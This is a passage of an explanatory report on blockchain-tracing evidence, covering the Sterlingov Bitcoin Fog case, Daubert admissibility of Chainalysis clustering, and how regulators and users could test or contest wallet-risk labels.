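- Heuristic 2 is behavioural. It groups addresses whose transactions share a service's habits, such as the amount of data in each transaction or its "lock time", the earliest moment at which the network may accept it. Chainalysis learns these habits partly by making test payments to the service.
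- Heuristic 3 uses information from outside the ledger, such as leaked data, court documents and address lists that exchanges share. The experts made little use of it in this case.

### The test for expert evidence

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes federal judges as gatekeepers who let a jury hear only reliable expert testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert has to show that four things are more likely than not:

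- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

Judges assess reliability using four factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They ask whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. A judge can find a method reliable even if it fails on one factor.

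A stricter wording of the rule took effect in December 2023. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) explains that the drafters of the new wording thought many courts had left juries to notice an expert's weak data or careless reasoning, when judges should have excluded such testimony. The drafters also wrote that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate.

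Police need much less to get a search warrant. They only have to show probable cause, which is roughly a fair chance that a search will turn up evidence. A federal appeals court noted in 2015 that it had never required a warrant application to meet the *Daubert* test. Earlier rulings in favour of blockchain tracing concerned warrants, so they didn't establish that a jury could hear tracing evidence.

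| Decision | Required showing | Does the other side get a say first? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a search warrant | Probable cause | Usually not |
| Admit an expert's testimony | More likely than not that it meets Rule 702 | Yes |
| Convict | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Yes |

### The defence's challenge

Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor "junk science". They argued that it had no known error rate and that nobody had peer-reviewed it, and they asked to see its source code.

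According to CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023), an opinion piece hostile to the company, Bisbee testified that she knew of no published work showing that Reactor was accurate and that Chainalysis judged it by customer feedback. Chainalysis then confirmed that it had not collected false-positive or false-negative rates for the software.

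The defence also had a report by Jonelle Still, director of investigations at the rival provider CipherTrace. Bitcoin Magazine quotes Still as calling the use of behavioural clustering "reckless". Still also objected that Reactor represents a whole service by one "root" address, which may not be the address that made a given payment. If a market pays someone from its 57th address but the analyst sees only the first, checking that first address on the public ledger will not reveal the payment. According to the report, police and other Chainalysis customers had complained to CipherTrace about errors, but this is a competitor's second-hand account.

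Mastercard later withdrew Still's testimony, and Fortune attributes the problem with the data to how CipherTrace collected them before Mastercard bought the company. The defence argued, without success, that this confirmed its point about the fallibility of blockchain analytics.

The withdrawal removed the factual basis for CipherTrace's figures, including the 64% discrepancy, but the objections that didn't rely on CipherTrace data, such as the missing error rate, remained.

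### Why the judge admitted the evidence

Judge Randolph Moss heard from most of the proposed experts in the summer of 2023, ruled from the bench that the evidence was admissible, and explained the decision in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) on 29 February 2024. Moss accepted that some of the heuristics had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors, but found substantial evidence that the software was "highly reliable" in clustering addresses and, "if anything, conservative".

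| *Daubert* factor | Moss's reason for finding it no obstacle |
|---|---|
| Testing | Experts on both sides had largely reproduced Reactor's results |
| Peer review | Academics widely approve of the co-spend heuristic, and rules tailored to one service don't suit ordinary peer review |
| Error rate | Undercover payments and other companies' tools supported the results, and no false positives had come to light |
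| General acceptance | Police and businesses rely widely on blockchain tracing, and Chainalysis is an "industry standard tool" |

The jury was free to disagree, and Moss noted that the defence could still challenge Reactor's accuracy at trial. He also noted that the defence had received extensive information about how the software worked. On 12 March 2024 the jury convicted Sterlingov on all counts. He was sentenced to 150 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of 'Bitcoin Fog' Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*.

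### What the corroboration could detect

Much of the ruling rests on separate checks of Reactor's results. They differ in the kind of mistake that they could have exposed.

| Check | Result | Could it expose a wrongly included address? | Could it expose a missed address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI's undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog | Reactor had identified 4 of 5 addresses | No | Yes |
| Exchange records under subpoena | Consistently matched, according to Scholl | Yes, for exchanges | Rarely |
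| A cooperating defendant's review of clustered addresses | 99.9146% accurate | Yes | Unlikely |
| Competitors' software | Similar, with slight differences | Only if its own data are sound | Only if its own data are sound |
| Sterlingov's pretrial testimony | Confirmed links between Bitcoin Fog and his accounts | For those links only | No |

The undercover payments can't support a claim about false positives, because all five addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog and none could be wrongly attributed to it. The sample is also too small to estimate coverage precisely. Even if the FBI had drawn the addresses at random, four out of five would be compatible with true coverage anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Patrick Tan's figure of 20% for the Bitcoin Fog addresses that Reactor missed seems to come from the one address it missed in this test.

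Scholl's experience with subpoenas is better evidence. When investigators subpoena an exchange about an address that Reactor attributes to it, the exchange can answer that the address belongs to someone else. Scholl said that investigators do this daily and that the exchanges' records consistently agreed with Reactor. But Bitcoin Fog had no compliance department to answer a subpoena, and Heuristic 2 uses different patterns for each service. A good record on exchanges is therefore weak evidence that Chainalysis chose the right patterns for this mixer.

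The cooperating defendant's review comes closest to providing an error rate. An accuracy of 99.9146% means about one mistake in 1,170 addresses. If the same rate applied to the 900,000 addresses attributed to Bitcoin Fog, about 770 would be wrong, too few to make much difference to the total amount of money. According to Thomson Reuters, the leading companies regard 99% accuracy as their minimum, which would allow 9,000 mistakes. However, a cooperating defendant has a reason to please the prosecution, and accuracy may differ for another set of addresses.

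Moss treated analyses made with competitors' software as confirming Reactor's results, but one of them came from the defence's own expert, who worked for CipherTrace. If nobody can verify CipherTrace's data, they are no more reliable as support for Reactor than as criticism of it.

CipherTrace's 64% discrepancy can be consistent with both sides having "largely" reproduced the results, if the two findings measure different things. Suppose a mixer has 1,000 addresses. The co-spend heuristic finds 400, which handled $90 million, and behavioural clustering finds the other 600, which handled $10 million in equal amounts. A rival firm that rejects 64% of the behavioural group disputes 384 addresses, or 38% of the total, but only about 6% of the money. That would hardly matter to a jury deciding whether the mixer laundered large sums, but it could determine whether the owners of those 384 addresses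 have a clean record or an illicit label.

Sterlingov's testimony supports particular links between Bitcoin Fog and his accounts. Either a customer or an operator would have such links, so the links alone could not show that he ran the service.

### Does wide use show accuracy?

Fortune thought some of Moss's reasoning was circular, because he treated the popularity of blockchain analysis, and of Chainalysis in particular, as a reason to trust it. The criticism is partly right. Wide use is evidence of accuracy when users learn about mistakes and stop buying a product that makes many. Detectives who send subpoenas do learn about mistakes, but an exchange that turns away a customer because of a label usually doesn't, so it could use a bad label for years without noticing.

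The fourth *Daubert* factor also refers to the relevant scientific community. Police forces and banks are customers, and their reliance on a tool doesn't show that scientists would vouch for it. Moss did have scientific support for the co-spend heuristic, which even CipherTrace's expert considered highly reliable, but that support did not extend to Heuristic 2.

If each service needs its own rule, each rule needs its own test, because the success of one rule doesn't show that another works. Moss's answer that tailored rules don't suit ordinary peer review is reasonable, since no journal would want a separate paper on every dark market. But Chainalysis could have supplied such tests without publishing the rules, by hiding some of a service's known addresses from its analysts and reporting how many addresses the finished rule got right and wrong.

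Moss also discounted Still's description of Heuristic 2 as "error-prone", because CipherTrace was developing a competing version. This point has some force, since a company is unlikely to build its own version of a method it considers hopeless. But someone can believe in behavioural clustering and still think that a competitor does it badly. Bisbee, who worked for the company that sells Reactor, also had a commercial interest.

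Moss had strong grounds for admitting the co-spend evidence and much weaker grounds for admitting Heuristic 2. Admitting both was still defensible, because the government had other evidence and the defence could put these weaknesses to the jury.

### Source code and sealed heuristics

TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, which criticises the ruling, reports that the court refused to let Sterlingov or his experts see Reactor's source code. Prosecutors had opposed the expert the defence proposed to review it, arguing that this person had an incentive to abuse the access. TFTC considers the refusal a severe handicap because the defence could not check for itself whether software without a known error rate was reliable.

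Moss thought the defence could also check Reactor's results by hand. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* explains that anyone can test the results for a particular cluster with the public ledger, "a pad of paper, a pencil, and hours of work". That is reasonable for a sample of addresses, but checking all 900,000 at one minute each would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

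Checking Reactor's output by hand can establish that it applied a rule correctly, for example by confirming that two addresses supplied inputs to the same transaction, but not that the rule identifies the right owner. Reading the source code might reveal a programming mistake, but measuring how often a correct program names the wrong owner requires addresses whose owners are known independently.

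The defence needed the exact patterns to repeat the checks for Heuristic 2. In September 2023, at Moss's urging, the government gave Sterlingov's lawyers a more detailed account from Chainalysis. It explained how the behavioural rules worked, how Chainalysis weighed them, and which behaviour, called "kickouts", would stop it from adding an address to a cluster. The parties then argued over whether Sterlingov could read the account himself.

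In *United States v. Sterlingov*, Judge Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 30 November 2023 that Sterlingov could not see the details of the heuristics the government used to analyze blockchain transactions. Only his lawyers, and experts who signed a protective order, could see them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions* reproduces the reasoning at length.

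The main reason was the risk of evasion. Moss compared the details to the precise timing of account activity that police might use to recognise a gang of bank robbers. The gang may know that police watch the timing, but it would need the exact figures to avoid detection. The government told Moss that Chainalysis still used these rules, including in important criminal and national-security cases, and that removing the sensitive parts would leave little of use to the defendant.

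Moss also found that Sterlingov had little need to see the material in person. The prosecution did not plan to use it as evidence, and it did not exist when the experts wrote their reports. His lawyers did not claim that he had special expertise, and after several weeks with the material they were not sure how they would use it. The parties seemed to agree that it was irrelevant to whether he ran Bitcoin Fog. They disagreed only about how much of the mixer's business came from dark markets, and Still appeared to concede that a substantial part did.

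The defence objected that the order treated Sterlingov as guilty because it assumed he would misuse what he read. Moss answered that courts sometimes restrict what a defendant may see despite the presumption of innocence, as they do with classified information.

Disclosing the rules under seal was a reasonable compromise for one trial because it let the defendant's expert examine them without revealing them to criminals. But independent researchers can't test sealed rules, and a protective order can prevent one defendant's expert from warning the next about a mistake. A customer whose exchange relies on the same rules has no lawyer with access to them.

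### How much other courts have tested

Schwinger lists several further decisions in favour of blockchain analysis, but none of them tested clustering in the way that Moss's hearings did.

In *United States v. Crater*, an appeals court upheld the testimony of a CipherTrace expert who had no computer science degree. The expert had told the jury that a coin its promoter was selling did not exist on any public blockchain, a finding that did not require linking addresses to people. In *SEC v. Balina*, nobody disputed that the address belonged to the defendant. In *United States v. Arcaro*, the FBI used tracing to check restitution claims from people who said they had lost money to the BitConnect fraud. Claimants had to prove that they had paid BitConnect from a wallet they controlled, and nobody raised a valid objection to the process.

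In *SEC v. Terraform Labs*, the court excluded a blockchain expert over his qualifications, because he could not name any specific tool he had used in his professional experience. It would therefore be a mistake to count these cases as separate confirmations that commercial clusters are accurate.

### The appeal

Sterlingov's two main grounds for appeal were that prosecutors had not tied him to a crime in Washington, D.C., and that they had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). At the hearing on 12 May 2026, the judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, seemed undecided (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial*). Most of the argument concerned whether Bitcoin Fog had operated in Washington at all (Index.vn, *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Tests DOJ Theory*).

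ZippFeed's *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Puts DOJ's Global Crypto Jurisdiction Theory on Trial*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the judges also pressed the government on its "IP overlap" analysis. Such an analysis looks for accounts that repeatedly connect from the same internet address at about the same time, which suggests that one person may control them. It can mislead when many people share an address, as customers of a service that hides their own addresses do.

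The D.C. Circuit affirmed Sterlingov's convictions on 25 September 2026 in case No. 24-3161. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the government had adequately connected his conduct to Washington and had presented sufficiently reliable forensic evidence to link him to the mixer.

As Law360 describes it, the second finding concerns the link between the defendant and the service. The prosecution based that link partly on IP overlap, while clustering mostly concerned the link between the service and its 900,000 addresses. Law360's summary names neither technique, so it does not support citing the decision as approval of Heuristic 2. Appeals courts also normally overturn a ruling on expert evidence only if the trial judge abused their discretion. Even an explicit endorsement of Moss's ruling would therefore mean only that the ruling was permissible,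 not that Reactor's labels are accurate.

### How a new case would differ

When Moss assessed Reactor, nobody had published an independent comparison of its results with seized records. A judge hearing the same challenge today would have the Delft study, *Ghost Clusters*, which would mostly help the prosecution. The study is far better evidence about false positives than five undercover payments or an expert's recollection, and the low coverage of BestMixer supports the view that Chainalysis's clustering is conservative.

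The defence could also cite new evidence from Müller and colleagues that the reliability of even the co-spend heuristic varies from one service to another. A careful judge could accept Reactor in general and still ask for a test of the rules behind the label at issue. Rule 702 provides for this, because it requires both a reliable method and a reliable application of that method to the facts of the case.

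"Conservative" would also need a more exact meaning. Leaving out doubtful addresses tends to make a mixer's total business look smaller, which usually favours the defendant, but the omission has no predictable effect on the share that appears to come from crime. The true share at Bitcoin Fog was below 23% if the missing addresses mostly served lawful customers, and higher if they mostly served dark markets.

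### What admissibility means for a closed account

A provider can truthfully tell an exchange that a federal court admitted its evidence, but Moss decided only that a jury could hear it. The jury also heard cross-examination and much else, whereas an exchange that closes an account because of a label may be relying on the label alone.

How much a label can prove depends heavily on the other evidence. Suppose a flag has the 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate of the earlier examples. If the other evidence already puts the chance that someone is a criminal at 50%, the flag raises it to about 99%. If the exchange knows nothing else about the customer, the chance after a flag may be only 8%, as in those examples.

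In addition, the experts in *Sterlingov* defended their attribution of addresses to a mixer and their tracing of payments, not a customer's risk score.

An exchange's decision to hold funds is closer to a search warrant than to a criminal conviction. Probable cause allows police to look for more evidence, and a good label can likewise justify a short hold while the exchange asks where the money came from. Keeping the money or closing the account for good should depend on what the exchange finds. The exchange doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, since losing an account is much less serious than going to prison, and requiring a *Daubert* hearing before every hold would make it impossible to stop stolen money in time.

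## Who tests the labels

When Judge Moss admitted Chainalysis's evidence, the company kept no central record of Reactor's mistakes, and American anti-money-laundering law did not require it to. The law's testing duties apply to financial firms, which generally do not include companies that only sell labels to them. Others could check a label, but each sees only part of the evidence.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see | Duty |
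|---|---|---|---|
| Screening provider | Its tags, rules and clusters | The exchange's customer files | No general duty to test accuracy |
| Exchange | Scores, identity documents, results of its own reviews | How the provider made the label | Run a compliance programme and have it tested |
| Exchange's auditor | The programme's records and a sample of alerts | The provider's evidence | Test the programme |
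| Financial supervisor | The records of every firm it supervises | The provider's evidence, unless a firm can supply it | Examine programmes |
| Academic | The ledger, public tags and whatever a company or the police share | Most customer files and commercial labels | None |
| Court | What the parties bring | Labels that nobody disputes in court | Rule on the evidence in the case |

Suppose a provider links Ana's address to a drug market. The provider knows which tag and which clustering rule produced the link. The exchange knows who Ana is and can ask for the receipt for the car she sold. Testing the label requires both companies' information, but the American rules do not specifically require them to combine it.

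### Testing the programme

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law on money laundering, requires financial institutions to have an independent audit function to test their compliance programmes. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a rule proposed in April, would keep that requirement. A firm could use outside auditors or its own staff, but not the compliance officer, and generally not anyone who reports to that officer. Outside auditors could not also help run the programme.

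The auditor would check whether the firm has an effective programme and allocates its resources according to its own risk assessment. FinCEN wants auditors to use objective criteria and not to substitute their own judgement for the firm's. An error rate is an objective criterion, so an auditor could measure one, but the proposal doesn't require it. An exchange that documents its risks, trains its staff and reviews every alert on time might get a clean report even if 92% of the customers it blocks are innocent.

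FinCEN comes closer to a duty of accuracy in one passage, where it expects firms to ensure that the information behind their risk assessments is "reasonably current, complete, and accurate". An auditor could fairly cite that passage when asking an exchange how it knows its provider's labels are right. But FinCEN also suggests payments that other institutions have flagged as a source of this information. If one exchange wrongly flags Ana and a second relies on that flag, a third may think that two firms have independently found her suspicious.

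The proposal would give supervisors less room to criticise weak testing at banks. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the agency generally would not take enforcement action against a bank with a properly designed programme unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and the agencies' rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). It is unclear whether wrongly blocking many customers could count as a systemic failure.

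### Guidance on models

Banks also have guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. It covers much of what a buyer of wallet labels ought to do. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the main bank regulators issued jointly on 17 April, recommends comparing a model's output with actual outcomes, having independent experts challenge the model, and watching for deterioration. The advice extends to products from vendors that keep their code and data secret, and a bank should still learn how such a product works, what data its makers used and how well it performs.

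The guidance is not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that ignoring it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism of a bank, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not addressed to cryptocurrency exchanges, which American law usually treats as money services businesses, or to stablecoin issuers that are not banks.

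Even at a large bank, the guidance would cover only some of the tools that produce a label. It covers statistical classifiers but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, including the language-model agents that trace funds or draft case notes. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it probably excludes the co-spend heuristic. A bank could therefore validate its classifier carefully without ever testing the clusters that the classifier uses as input.

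The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are the bank's own losses, misstated accounts and poor decisions. If a model wrongly closes Ana's account, her loss would matter under this definition mainly if it cost the bank money, for example through a lawsuit.

The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement about applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering systems, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. The statement was explanatory and had created no new supervisory expectations, so withdrawing it removed no duty. The bigger threat to model testing is that FinCEN shares the industry's doubts about whether these principles suit anti-money-laundering programmes at all, partly because of the burden. The need to respond quickly to new scams is a poor reason to drop validation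 altogether, because the guidance already lets banks use a model before validating it in urgent cases, provided they limit its use or monitor it more closely.

### Stablecoin issuers

The April proposal for stablecoin issuers under the GENIUS Act does not appear to have become final by early December 2026. The proposed requirements would take effect 12 months after the final rule is published, according to Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act*. But the accounting firm BDO lists the next step as a final rule effective by 18 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. The rule could meet that date only if the Treasury shortened the 12-month delay. Otherwise, issuers will have the Act's general duties for a time without the detailed rules on testing.

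Under the stablecoin proposal described in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an issuer would need independent testing of its anti-money-laundering programme, on much the same terms as a bank. It would also need a separate testing or audit function for sanctions, with enough expertise and authority to find "weaknesses and deficiencies".

The sanctions controls would have to identify and stop transactions that would violate or "may violate" sanctions, including transfers between people who have never dealt with the issuer. Missing a sanctioned address would plainly count as a deficiency if a tester found it. The proposal has no equally clear category for freezing an innocent stranger's address. Issuers would not have to file suspicious activity reports on transfers between strangers, so those people would avoid defensive reports, but the issuer could still freeze their addresses.

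When a court or federal agency lawfully orders a freeze, the issuer has to comply. Checking the address is then mainly up to whoever sought or issued the order.

### European rules

The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027 and covers crypto companies. An independent audit function or an outside expert must test each company's policies and controls. Companies may use AI to help decide whether to take on or keep a customer, but a person has to play a meaningful part in the decision. The regulation sets no maximum error rate for screening software.

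From 2028, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms and groups, which can include crypto companies. National supervisors will remain responsible for the rest. AMLA could ask several exchanges how often their reviews overturned labels bought from the same provider, a comparison that no single exchange can make. However, its job does not include certifying the providers.

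The EU's AI Act regulates a detector according to its use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not a private firm's screening for money laundering, and its introductory text also excludes the administrative work of financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive suspicious activity reports. The list does cover some police uses, such as judging the reliability of evidence or profiling people during an investigation. The same classifier could therefore need documented accuracy and data checks when police use it for one of those purposes, but not when an exchange uses it to block a deposit.

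The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A postponement would affect police tools far more than exchange screening, which is mostly outside the high-risk category.

Data-protection law comes closer to requiring accurate labels. Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* that European police must distinguish facts from estimates such as clusters. Police must also correct a result that turns out to be false and tell anyone they shared it with. But the law allows estimates, and correcting an error after someone finds it is a much weaker safeguard than looking for errors in advance.

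### What a mistake costs the firm

An exchange that misses a criminal risks a fine. If it wrongly blocks an innocent customer, it usually loses a few fees. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed criminal costs the exchange $10,000 on average, allowing for the small chance of a very large fine, and that blocking an innocent customer costs it $50. If p is the chance that a flagged customer is a criminal, blocking is the cheaper choice when

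p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 50,

or whenever p is above about 0.5%. At the 8% precision of the earlier examples, the exchange would block everyone the system flagged.

If the exchange had to compensate each innocent customer for a $2,000 loss, the break-even point would rise to 17%, and blocking everyone at 8% would no longer make sense. But the fine may understate the harm that a missed criminal does to victims. If that harm averaged $100,000, the break-even point would be 2% when everyone's losses were counted, and blocking at 8% would be justified again. Nobody can tell whether blocking is justified without knowing the precision, and an exchange that pays almost nothing for its mistakes has little reason to measure it.

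Providers have a similar incentive. If a provider misses the wallet used in a famous theft, its customers and rivals will probably notice, but if it mislabels a private person, the exchange may close that person's account and never learn that the label was wrong.

FinCEN's more lenient enforcement could help innocent customers, because banks that fear fines less have less reason to block people on weak evidence. The agency would also consider whether a bank uses tools such as AI that show its programme to be effective. If it gave credit for such tools only to banks that report how many innocent customers the tools flag, banks would have a reason to measure that number. That would also serve a stated goal of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which is to extend financial services to people who lack them.

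### Secrecy and confidential audits

Providers say they keep their methods secret mainly because criminals would change their behaviour if they knew the exact rules, and because competitors could copy data that took years of test payments and investigation to collect. Both are good reasons not to publish the rules or the full list of labels. Fröwis and colleagues recognise both interests and suggest that defendants might receive a description of how a tool works and how investigators used it, instead of its source code.

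Neither reason rules out a confidential audit. An auditor could give the provider a list of addresses whose owners are known from other records, collect the labels it returns, and publish only the error rates. The auditor would not need to see the provider's rules. The sealed disclosure in the *Sterlingov* case went further and included them.

The concern about helping criminals applies more to publishing what a provider misses. A table showing that it recognises only a quarter of one type of service could help launderers, so the auditor could give those figures to supervisors and customers in confidence. How often the provider accuses innocent people is much less useful to launderers, so there is little reason to keep that figure secret.

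Somebody also has to pay for testing the labels. A provider that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A group of exchanges could instead share the cost, or a supervisor could commission the audit and require the firms it oversees to cooperate.

### What the audit would contain

The auditor needs ground truth that the provider has not already used to build or correct its labels. Müller and colleagues used company lists, which shows that public authorities can obtain such data without waiting to seize a server. The lists would need to be renewed regularly, because a provider learns something from every address it receives in a test.

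A hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes if the file changes, can help test the labels on services that police later seize. Every week, a provider could publish a code for its complete list of labels without revealing the labels. After a raid, it would give an auditor the list from the week before. The auditor would recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered the list, then compare the list with the seized server.

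Error rates should be reported separately for each type of label. A provider may be excellent at recognising exchanges and poor at recognising scams, and an average would hide that. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen scam labels and finds every one correct, the true error rate is probably below 1%. To show that a screen flags fewer than one innocent wallet in 10,000, the auditor would need to test about 30,000 innocent wallets and find none flagged.

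The auditor needs the exchange's identity records to compare groups of users, since the provider doesn't know customers' nationalities. With 1,000 innocent customers from each of two groups, false-positive rates of 1% and 3% would produce about 10 and 30 flags, which is usually enough to reveal the difference. The auditor should test both the attributions and the final risk scores this way.

### Recording where a label came from

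Fröwis and colleagues designed a record for police forces to attach to the tags and clusters they share. This invented example shows what the record for a label on Ana's address might look like, with an added note on joint payments.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | Received payments from ransomware victims |
| Source | A victim's public post, with an archived copy |
| Who added it, and when | A named analyst, 3 March 2026, with a digital signature |
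| How | Read by a person, not collected by a program |
| Clustering rule | Co-spend heuristic, with suspected joint payments removed |
| State of the ledger | The identifier of the latest block at the time |
| Cluster code | A hash of the sorted list of addresses in the cluster |

Each entry gives information that a score alone does not. The word "ransomware" could mean that Ana extorted money or that she paid a ransom. A tag that an investigator copied from an organisation's own website deserves more trust than one that an unknown program collected at an unknown time. The cluster code changes whenever an address joins or leaves, so an exchange can tell whether the cluster that got Ana blocked has since changed.

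CoinJoins, which are joint payments, mislead the co-spend heuristic. Fröwis and colleagues applied the heuristic without any filter to Bitcoin's history up to April 2018 and got about 40 million clusters. About 723,000 of them, or 1.8%, contained at least one suspected CoinJoin, and the problem was worse among large clusters.

The record shows where a label came from, but the label may still be false, because a careless analyst can sign a false tag. The proposal's worked example also uses MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct two different files with the same hash, so a real system would need a newer one. A provider shouldn't send every exchange the name of a victim or informant. It could give the exchange the type of source and let only the auditor see the rest.

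A log of corrections would complete the record. For each label that turned out to be wrong, it would give the date the provider added the label, when and how the error was discovered, what caused it, and which customers had received the label. Fröwis and colleagues add that the provider has to mark the corrected address or exclude it from clustering, because otherwise the next automatic run may attach the same false label again. Exchanges that had copied the label would also have to remove it and check whether they had blocked anyone because of it.

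## How an affected user can contest a label

Suppose Ana, who lives in Lisbon, sells her car to a stranger for 6,000 USDC and sends the money to her exchange. The exchange's screening provider has labelled her address as part of a drug market's cluster, so the exchange holds the deposit and tells her only that it is "under review".

The exchange probably doesn't know why the provider applied the label, and how much either company has to tell Ana depends largely on where she lives.

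### Asking the exchange

Ana should start with the exchange, because only the exchange can release the deposit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to a copy of the personal data the exchange holds on her and any available information about where the data came from. The exchange normally has a month to answer. She can also demand that it correct inaccurate data and ask it to restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks.

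Suppose a user sells her car for cryptocurrency and her address is labelled as belonging to a drug market. She can prove that she controls the address by signing a message with its private key, and the exchange can check her identity against her passport. Together with the sale contract for the car, this is good evidence that the address belongs to a private seller and not to a drug market. It can't rule out that she also works for the market, but it gives the exchange something to weigh against the label.

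The exchange may be reluctant to answer fully because its licence from the provider can require it to keep attributions, exposure figures and even screenshots confidential. That contract can't cancel Ana's legal rights, but EU law does forbid the exchange from telling her whether it has reported her to the authorities.

The exchange can't refuse merely because a blockchain is involved. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). Under the guidelines, a user's public identifier is personal data if someone could identify the user from it by means "reasonably likely to be used". Ana's identifier easily meets that test because the exchange has her passport on file. The EDPB concedes that deleting a ledger entry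 may be technically impossible, and suggests that a later transaction cancelling the earlier one can sometimes serve as a correction. Ana's case is easier because the label is in the provider's database, where the provider can change it without altering the ledger.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The article doesn't require machine learning, so a fixed rule that holds every deposit above 25% taint also counts as automated processing.

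The right also applies after a blockchain program has carried out a decision. If a lending program automatically refused wallets with high risk scores, and Article 22 covered that refusal, the company responsible would need to have a human reviewer reconsider it. According to the EDPB, this applies whatever the blockchain has recorded.

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation adds rules for exchanges from July 2027. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows them to make decisions using automated processes or AI on three conditions:

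- The system uses only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's customer-checking rules.
- A person plays a meaningful part in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to change how closely the firm checks a customer.
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

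The list of decisions that require human involvement does not include a temporary hold on an existing customer's deposit. Closing Ana's account would clearly require it, but the exchange could argue that holding her 6,000 USDC does not. The right to an explanation is not limited to listed decisions, so she could use it for the hold as well. However, that right belongs to "the customer", so it may not cover someone whose tokens were frozen by an issuer they had never dealt with.

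If the exception for reports is read narrowly, Ana can't challenge the decision to report her but can still challenge the hold. If it is read widely, it covers everything connected with the report, so an exchange that reported every deposit it held would never have to explain a hold. The narrow reading fits the article's purpose better, since Ana can contest a hold without learning whether a report exists.

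The same article could help people who have been labelled illicit. It requires a firm that processes data about criminal offences to have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions, and to use accurate, up-to-date data from reliable sources. A risk score alone doesn't distinguish an allegation from a conviction. If a label such as "drug market" counts as data about an offence, an exchange could not treat a provider's inference as though a court had confirmed it.

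In many disputes, it will matter whether a person played a "meaningful" part in the decision. The Spanish data-protection regulator (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, recommends looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A junior analyst with ten minutes per case, no access to the provider's evidence and no power to release funds would do badly on most of these.

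### When the score is the decision

The exchange may tell Ana that it relied on the provider's label, while the provider may tell her that it only supplied information. A woman known in court papers as OQ had the same problem in Germany. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the decisions.

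The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

The CJEU's main practical reason for treating the score itself as a decision was to close a gap in protection that also exists in wallet screening. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

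The ruling doesn't automatically cover every wallet score because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it rests on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. Suppose an exchange holds 1,000 deposits because of a provider's score. If its staff release only 20 after review, the score determines the outcome in practice. That is much harder to argue if they release 600. Ana can't see these numbers, so she would need a regulator or a court to obtain them.

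TRM Labs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes restrictions that bar users from relying on its products as the sole basis for a decision. However, the CJEU looked at what lenders did with the scores. If an exchange ignored TRM's restrictions and blocked almost everyone with a high score, the restrictions would probably not defeat Ana's argument.

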